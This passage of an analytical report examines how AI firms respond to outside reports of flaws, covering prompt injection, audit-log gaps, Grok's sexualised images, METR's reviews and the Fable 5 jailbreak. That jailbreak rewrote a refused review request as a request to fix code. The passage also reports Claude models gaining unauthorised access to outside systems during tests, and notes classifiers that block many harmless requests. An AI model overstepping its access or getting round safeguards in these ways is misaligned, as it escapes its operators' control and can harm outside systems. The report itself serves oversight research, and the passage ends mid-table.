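FireTail has built software to detect hidden characters, so it benefits if customers worry about them. Still, systems from Google's rivals resisted such text, which suggests that filtering it is practical. Nothing in the January results indicates that the publicity had changed Google's approach.

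Google has acted quickly on other calendar attacks. It described a "focused, high-priority effort" to deal with the prompt injections in one research paper, including extra confirmations before sensitive actions (quoted in Evoke Security, 2025). TechBriefly (2026) reported in January that Google had patched a flaw, found by Miggo Security, that let an invitation leak private calendar data. Google apparently takes an attack more seriously if it leaks data or performs an action than if it only misinforms the user.

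Google's written rules draw the line somewhat differently. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accept prompt injections into tools whose answers feed "decisions that directly affect victim users". A false meeting link arguably qualifies, since the user decides whether to click it. But Google excluded prompt injections from a separate AI bounty it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A researcher who read both could reasonably be unsure what Google wanted.

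### Fixed without notice

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, came across a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log while testing a product that relied on the log. The log is supposed to record which files Copilot opens for each user. But if a user slightly changed the wording of a request, Copilot would summarise a file and leave no record of having opened it. Korman concluded that ordinary users could cause the same gap by accident.

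Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* recounts how Microsoft handled a Copilot problem that a researcher had reported at once. Microsoft began trying to reproduce the problem on 7 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed, while his report was still marked as "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

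Microsoft declined to give the flaw a CVE number. It first said that it issues numbers "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and this fix would reach everyone automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft promised in 2024, after attackers had stolen a master key to its cloud, to issue numbers for critical cloud flaws even if customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then told Korman that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below critical. He accepts that this answer fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

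The fix itself seems to have worked. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes repeating the kind of request that had caused the gap and finding the file listed in the log. This was a single test, but the person who ran it had no stake in Korman's complaint.

Microsoft's first reason would be sound for many cloud flaws, because customers may have nothing to do if a company closes a hole before anyone uses it. But repairing an audit log in August can't add the entries that were missing in June. A hospital that had to prove who opened a patient's file, or an employer investigating a departing employee, needed to know that its old records might be incomplete. Only Microsoft could notify all of these customers, but it left them to learn of the problem from Korman's blog.

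Microsoft did let Korman publish, so it was not trying to keep the flaw secret forever. Michael Bargury, of the AI security firm Zenity, had already shown the same problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, and Korman says Bargury had disclosed it too. Microsoft still left it unfixed for nearly a year, then began changing the product within six days of Korman's report. Neither account explains why Microsoft acted on the second report.

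### Warned but not acted on

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode to Grok's video tool, and critics warned about where Grok's image and video features were heading. One expert later recalled calling Grok "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised" (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*). By the new year, X users were asking Grok to undress women in photos the women had posted themselves. One of the women, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, had shared a picture of herself in bed with her cat.

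The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a summary written by an AI system, reports that Grok generated around 3 million of these images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. Nobody can have checked whether the people in 3 million images had consented, so the larger number is best read as an estimate of sexualised images, whether or not they were consensual.

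In mid-January X announced that it would block users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where this was illegal. SpaceDaily reported the announcement alongside a campaigner's reply that "belated fixes cannot undo this harm". By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and three Asian countries had banned Grok.

Measurements suggest that xAI could have acted sooner. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 images sampled from Grok's X account around the end of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. If xAI could cut it that far in about two weeks, technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the delay in the months before. The fix was incomplete, because Grok's website and app could still produce much more explicit images than Grok on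 X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quoted the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who thought Grok was still below the standard of other mainstream tools.

The right warning is easy to pick out afterwards, because developers receive many predictions of harm and nobody seems to have counted how many come true. But xAI could assess this one without a secret exploit or a long investigation, since it concerned a feature that anyone could see and that competitors restricted. Acting on it required a decision from people who could change the product, and staff who process bug reports rarely have that authority.

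### When a refusal is reasonable

Google's rules exclude prohibited content that users generate "in your own session", which covers most jailbreaks. This is sensible if the output affects only the person who deliberately sought it, such as a user who works hard to make a chatbot swear. But output can also harm people outside the session, as Grok's images of women did and as a weapon built with a chatbot's help would. Marek's finding is somewhere in between, because people can misuse medicines on themselves or on others.

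The argument that an attack has no real security impact is stronger when the attacker could do the same harm without it. A jailbreak that produces a recipe found in any library adds little to what the attacker could already do. Google's defence of Gemini is weaker because hidden text gives the attacker something new, a false message that the victim can't see on the screen. OpenAI's argument was fair in May 2024, when Rehberger had shown only that an attacker could plant memories, but it was poor after June.

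Google also says it keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this reason and dispute it, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, that is a reason not to promise a quick fix, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't describe a jailbreak to the people who will eventually have to fix it.

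"We can't reproduce it" is a fair answer if staff have tried often enough under the same conditions. Marek's framing works 70% of the time, so five attempts would all fail only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if a flaw appears in one attempt out of ten, five attempts will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and staff would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that closes a report because it couldn't reproduce the flaw should say how many times it tried and on which version.

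In September 2025 Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported that Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, was not logging several kinds of change to an agent, such as removing the login requirement. Microsoft reproduced the problem within two weeks and rated it important. By October, four of the five missing events were appearing in the log. Microsoft said the fifth was being logged as intended and changed its documentation to match.

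In November Datadog found that two of the four repaired events had become unreliable again. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Microsoft asked for more test data in December and said a week later that another fix was in development. In January one event was appearing some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft said its engineers could not replicate the fault. Datadog published eight days later, saying that the gaps remained.

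Datadog sells software that detects tampering with such agents, so it has an interest in the story. But Microsoft had reproduced the original fault and promised a further fix when it returned, so its last answer is hard to accept without details. Both companies may be reporting honestly, because cloud software can behave differently for different customers, and an event that is only sometimes missing could easily be present whenever Microsoft's engineers look.

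### Does fear of lawsuits keep companies quiet?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may deliberately leave reports of dangerous flaws unanswered. If a company acknowledges a flaw in writing and someone later uses it to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can show that the company knew.

In 2024 legal scholars warned that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI later retreated from its support.

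This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company has ignored a report for that reason. The scholars were writing about records that developers create themselves, whereas Barton-Cooper's email to xAI is already a record. Refusing to answer doesn't delete it, and a jury might think worse of a company that read such a warning and did nothing. Fear of liability makes more sense as a reason to avoid a detailed reply, in which staff would have to write down how serious they think the flaw is.

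The few known cases don't fit the theory especially well either. OpenAI, which had supported the bill, thanked the team behind the cipher research, while Anthropic, which had opposed the bill, gave the team no useful reply. Two companies' handling of one report can't refute the theory, but it suggests that ordinary causes matter too, such as too many reports, too few staff and an inbox that nobody is responsible for. Anthropic's "process hiccup" looks like one of these.

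Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but there is no confirmed case of it. Better evidence would have to come from inside a company, for example from a former employee or from emails produced in a lawsuit. Somewhat more evidence supports concern for reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and a developer that grades its own jailbreak reports can protect that claim by grading them low.

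### Tests that developers arrange themselves

Developers also invite outsiders to test models before release or to review their safety claims. These outsiders can see much more than Marek can, but the developer decides whom to invite, what to show them and often what they may publish. If a company commissions five tests and publishes only the three it likes, the public will get the wrong impression even if every published result is accurate.

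Outside testers may have little influence on a company even when it invites them. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI does this kind of testing, and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen, but argue over how severe the flaws are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

The terms are clearest in the work of METR, the organisation that grew out of the team behind GPT-4's TaskRabbit test. In August 2026 Anthropic completed its *Risk Report* (2026) on its models and published a redacted version. Part of the report argues that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The report lists several limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

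METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

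Readers who saw only Anthropic's conclusion and METR's agreement would miss most of the criticism. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, the safety argument weakens as models become more capable.

METR also relied partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission made the monitoring look better, and the public learned this only because METR was free to mention it.

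That freedom depended on Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to only minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and could not inspect the underlying evidence.

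A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their wording to avoid a veto. METR's criticism was blunt, which suggests that this didn't happen much. The harder problem is that published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto, because the public can't see the reviews they block.

METR obtained better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement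 about redactions. Readers can now learn whether hidden evidence significantly affected the findings, though they still can't check that evidence themselves.

The November review agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim, in an earlier report, that such risks were very low. The two reviews suggest that METR is willing to criticise the company that hosts it.

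Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. The essay responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, modelled on supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

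The point about authority is the stronger of the two. METR's published criticism is some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, but it still can't demand a document or stop a release, as a bank supervisor might. The comparison with accountants is harder to apply, because few people understand these models well enough to review them, and many of those people know one another.

Even a reviewer without authority can lead a company to find incidents it had missed. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search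 had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

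## How did one report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Barton-Cooper reported a dangerous jailbreak to xAI and got only an automated reply. In June 2026, a report of an apparently much milder jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models three days after their release.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Anthropic had introduced the first Mythos model in April and given it only to selected organisations, because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic wanted these organisations, including Amazon, to repair their own systems before criminals had a similar tool. Mythos 5 also went only to selected partners. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic gave it much stricter safeguards against helping hackers.

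Anthropic gave its account on 12 June in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Much of the other information comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours...* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) and Fortune's *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

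| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic's own posts |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Unnamed sources; Amazon won't discuss it |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies call officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | An unnamed source on Anthropic's side |
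| 12 June, 5:21 pm | An export-control order reaches Anthropic | The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic switches off both models worldwide | Anthropic's statement; press reports for the time |
| 26 June | The government lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again | A second letter, which Axios quoted |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
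| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Anthropic's own posts |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

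Accounts differ on how Jassy came to raise the matter. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy then mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for details after Jassy mentioned the problem. If they asked earlier, they were already looking for faults in Fable.

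### What Amazon's researchers tested

Amazon doesn't seem to have published the report. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer who objects to NDAs. She runs Luta Security and described the report in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She thought she was the only outside expert to have read it. Officials had seen at least the findings. One told Cai and Haslett that the White House had run them past the National Security Agency.

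By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source software with vulnerabilities already on the CVE list and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less powerful Claude model, to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software.

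Scripts like these can be close to attack code, because one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. Moussouris acknowledged in the same interview that the scripts could be turned into a proof of concept, code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said proofs of concept were the main worry, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

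Anthropic's description also became slightly more serious. On 12 June the company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic should have included that detail in its first statement if it knew this by then, because finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are different abilities.

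### Was it a jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks was passing on what others had told him. He began the post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, by mentioning conversations with people inside and outside government, and he called his account "what I believe to be true".

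The most disputed point is whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first wouldn't do anything because it didn't consider the issue real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Anthropic could hardly have designed and tested a fix in 90 minutes, but it could have withdrawn the models, as it did within five hours of receiving the letter. It probably argued that there was little to fix and refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, in which case both sides could be describing the same response honestly.

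Anthropic called the finding a narrow bypass that gave access to routine defensive work. It said its safety classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in this margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones, but not clearly harmful ones. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks reported so far as minor.

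This reading is slightly generous. Anthropic's example of an ambiguous request is finding security vulnerabilities, which is what Fable did, and code that exploits a vulnerability seems closer to harm. The better argument for calling the bypass minor is that the flaws were easy to find and other models could find them too.

Moussouris went further and denied that it was a bypass. She argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, so Fable had done what a good security tool should do.

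The homework helper that may give hints but not answers shows why people could disagree. Suppose a pupil types in a wrong answer and asks the helper to correct it. The correction gives the pupil the right answer, even though correcting mistakes is an ordinary part of teaching. Similarly, Fable can't repair a flaw without finding it. Since Anthropic had set its classifiers to block requests to find vulnerabilities, getting the same help by rewording the request was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". Her real objection seems to be that Anthropic shouldn't block such work at all.

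She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding, so she was right that a fix would involve a tradeoff.

### What the parties had at stake

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Amazon stood to lose money if Fable went offline, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it also has many government customers, who would have been angry if it had known of a danger and said nothing. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response.

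Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader, and it was unlikely to choose somebody who would agree with the government. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. Her view of export controls was also well known, since she had spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on them, because wording added in 2013 accidentally covered defensive security work. That experience makes her unusually well qualified, but also unusually likely to see the same mistake again. Officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. No reader chosen by Amazon or the government seems to have published a description to compare with hers.

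The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the export controls.

A dispute over who could use Mythos is probably more relevant. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the White House, a couple of weeks before the Fable dispute the government threatened export controls over a foreign organisation with such ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the South Korean company quickly when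 asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

One unnamed source said the controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

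These older worries would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around, and only vetted partners could use it. Restricting it makes more sense if officials were worried about who those partners were. Mythos 5 also returned first, and only to named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which mentions an assessment of "diversion risks". The term usually means the risk of technology reaching the wrong hands. The jailbreak was probably not the officials' only reason for the order, though they may have restricted both because they are the same underlying model.

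### From the report to the headlines

Jassy reportedly told Bessent by phone that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the government's order restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that other models didn't reach the level Mythos had set.

Axios's sources said Amazon had accessed parts of Mythos that threatened national security. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that officials still believed days later that users could reach Mythos's more powerful hacking abilities through Fable. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, any answer that gets past Fable's safeguards, however trivial, could be said to come from Mythos. But someone who hears that a jailbreak gives access to Mythos will probably imagine the model that can carry out whole attacks.

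News outlets then changed the story further. We Got This Covered reported that the National Security Agency had "verified" Amazon's findings, although the official had claimed only that the White House ran them past the agency. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's Fable model* put the start of the 90-minute deadline at the evening letter instead of the 1 pm call. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the suspected China-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but the updated version of Albergotti's story, which Nolan was summarising, says only that the group had accessed Mythos.

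Accounts of the other companies' calls changed even more. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had contacted officials, but didn't name them or say what they reported. They may have found their own jailbreaks, repeated Amazon's or complained about something else. A source told Reuters that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised security concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Two weeks later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that officials had heard of researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" jailbreaking Fable, but Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The case for acting would be much stronger if five more companies had independently broken the safeguards, but nobody has publicly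 shown that any of them did.

Some coverage made the finding look smaller. The headline of *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the shutdown to "three little words". The article does mention the manual steps and explains that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. But someone who read only the headline would think the government had banned a model because it repaired software. Moussouris had encouraged this impression by suggesting T-shirts with the phrase on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back.

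### Was it reasonable to act before the facts were settled?

Governments sometimes have to act on a warning they can't yet confirm. Pausing a model is worthwhile if the chance that a jailbreak is serious, multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent in that case, is greater than the cost of the pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious jailbreak would allow $10 billion of damage over a weekend and that switching off the model for those two days would cost $50 million. Officials should then order the pause if they think there is more than a 0.5% chance that the jailbreak is serious.

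Officials had some reason to think the chance was higher than that. Anthropic had said Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so a flaw in the public version's safeguards deserved attention. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress against those safeguards before the launch. It built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable.

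The same calculation gives much less support to what followed. The losses from a pause grow every day, and officials should update *p* as they learn more. Fable was offline for nearly 19 days, including more than two weeks after Anthropic's technical staff had arrived in Washington to discuss the evidence. *H* includes only harm that the pause would prevent, which is very little if attackers can get the same help from another model.

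Evidence that attackers were already using the technique would have justified a longer suspension, as would evidence that it worked on many kinds of hacking task or led to discoveries that other public models couldn't make. No such evidence is public. Officials may have had secret intelligence about China, but in that case the jailbreak was not the main reason for the suspension, and Anthropic couldn't have solved the problem by fixing it.

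A voluntary pause of two or three days, while government testers repeated Amazon's work, would probably have been better for everyone. The administration made this hard by giving Anthropic 90 minutes and, according to the company, no details of the threat. Anthropic could still have offered to pause access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had done so or fixed the problem. In hindsight, Anthropic would have lost much less from a weekend offline than from the controls.

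S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. Officials did confer across departments, since senior people from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House had joined the calls with Amodei. But apparently no rule required any of them to have the finding tested first.

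The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not write the underlying laws with public AI systems in mind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Members of Congress raised the wider consequences for American AI companies in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Liccardo's office published.

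### What a comparison with other models would have shown

Government testers could have given the same code and requests to other companies' models that week. Amazon's researchers had already tested Opus, although no public account describes how well it did. On 12 June Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed, without a bypass.

Anthropic later published more results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Anthropic also asked eight models to demonstrate the one exploit, and all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. It didn't publish the prompts or say how many attempts each model needed. But anyone with the report, including Amazon and the government, could repeat the tests, so a false claim would have been risky.

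More than a hundred security professionals made a similar argument without testing the Amazon technique. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review and that other models, including Kimi, could do this too. Kahn counted about 100 signatures on 15 June, and Axios reported nearly 150 a day later.

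Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. Their signatures are weak evidence of what it contained but better evidence of what other models can do, because many of the signatories use such models at work. The signatories also had an interest in keeping a useful tool, though they found Fable's safeguards so strict that they joked about them on launch day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

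The letter went too far in saying that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. The signatories could have made their case with the narrower point that Amazon's technique had not shown Fable doing anything unusual.

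However, if every model can find the flaws in a test, the test is too easy to show which model is the most dangerous. Amazon's technique might also have let Fable find much subtler flaws that Haiku would miss. Suppose a test contained 15 easy flaws and five very hard ones. Three models that each found the easy flaws would look equally capable until somebody checked whether they could find the hard ones.

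A better test would have used difficult, previously unknown flaws and compared Fable's results under Amazon's technique with those of Mythos 5 and the best models from other companies. If Fable had nearly matched Mythos 5 and clearly beaten the other companies' models, the administration would have been right to worry. If it had done no better than those models, Anthropic's description would have been fair. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

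The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has staff who could run such a test. They met Anthropic's staff on 15 June, three days after the order, but the talks ended without agreement. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as a national security problem.

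The controls ended after Anthropic blocked the technique and agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful models, report significant jailbreaks, and help draft a common severity scale, the CJS. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither side had to admit a mistake, so the settlement does not show who was right about the original finding.

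### How CNAS would handle the next report

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, CNAS proposed a permanent process for handling such reports. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The two bodies would also receive new jailbreak reports, repeat each attack, try variations of it, and test it on other companies' models. They would then judge how serious the attack was, share the results within government, and decide what the public could safely learn.

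They would judge severity by asking four things:

- **Universality:** does the jailbreak work for one request, for many in one field, or across several fields?
- **Depth:** does it work for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself?
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous is the resulting help, and could people already get it elsewhere?
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak?

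On the public evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on universality and unlocks. Depth is harder to judge because people did several of the steps by hand. Diffusion rose quickly. Few people knew the technique on 11 June, but by 15 June its key phrase was in a headline, partly because Moussouris was trying to show how harmless it was.

The government would then choose a response to match. It could ask for a specific fix or broader changes to the safeguards, require users to prove their identity, or have the model withdrawn. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if attackers switched to another model.

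Testing other companies' models would be the most valuable addition, because it would have addressed Anthropic's main argument before the order instead of after it. The government would also have had to explain any difference in treatment. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. Officials could reply that GPT-5.5 was less capable, but they would need to show that the difference mattered for the jailbreak in question.

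The proposal lacks deadlines and a way for developers to appeal, both of which a company facing another 90-minute ultimatum would need. The proposal would also give the National Security Agency a large part in judging severity. The agency has the necessary expertise, but if the Washington Post's report is right, the agency wanted controls on Anthropic before Amazon's researchers had found anything.

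## How can the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic called Amazon's jailbreak minor, while officials treated it as a threat to national security. Two weeks after the export-control order, CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity was still contested. The industry had no agreed scale that either side could use to settle the argument.

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in July 2026. The idea comes from CVSS, which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, but a jailbreak score needs different inputs.

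### What CVSS measures

CVSS belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, and its latest version is 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw (for example, over the internet, without an account or without a victim clicking on anything) with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

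This works badly for Marek's fictional framing, which got an assistant to give advice on misusing medicines. It leaks no data and doesn't interrupt the service. If the person grading it sees no loss of integrity either, its CVSS score is 0, as it is for any flaw that affects none of the three. Another grader might count the forbidden answer as a slight loss of integrity. Under version 3.1, an older version that many organisations still use, the score is then 5.3, because anyone can easily carry out the attack over the internet. But a jailbreak that makes the same assistant swear or explain how to build a weapon would also score 5.3.

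The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures damage to computer systems, but a jailbroken model usually keeps working normally. The harm occurs outside the system, when the attacker uses the answer. A score for jailbreaks therefore has to account for how useful the answer is to the attacker, which CVSS has no way to record.

Intigriti, a bug-bounty company, still considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings. For example, CVSS would suit the flaw that let an outsider read a Claude user's private data, since that was a plain loss of confidentiality.

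### The four axes of the CJS

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains from it, and the other two measure how soon it could cause real-world harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if it adds nothing | 4 points for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
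| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability | A technique that works on many |
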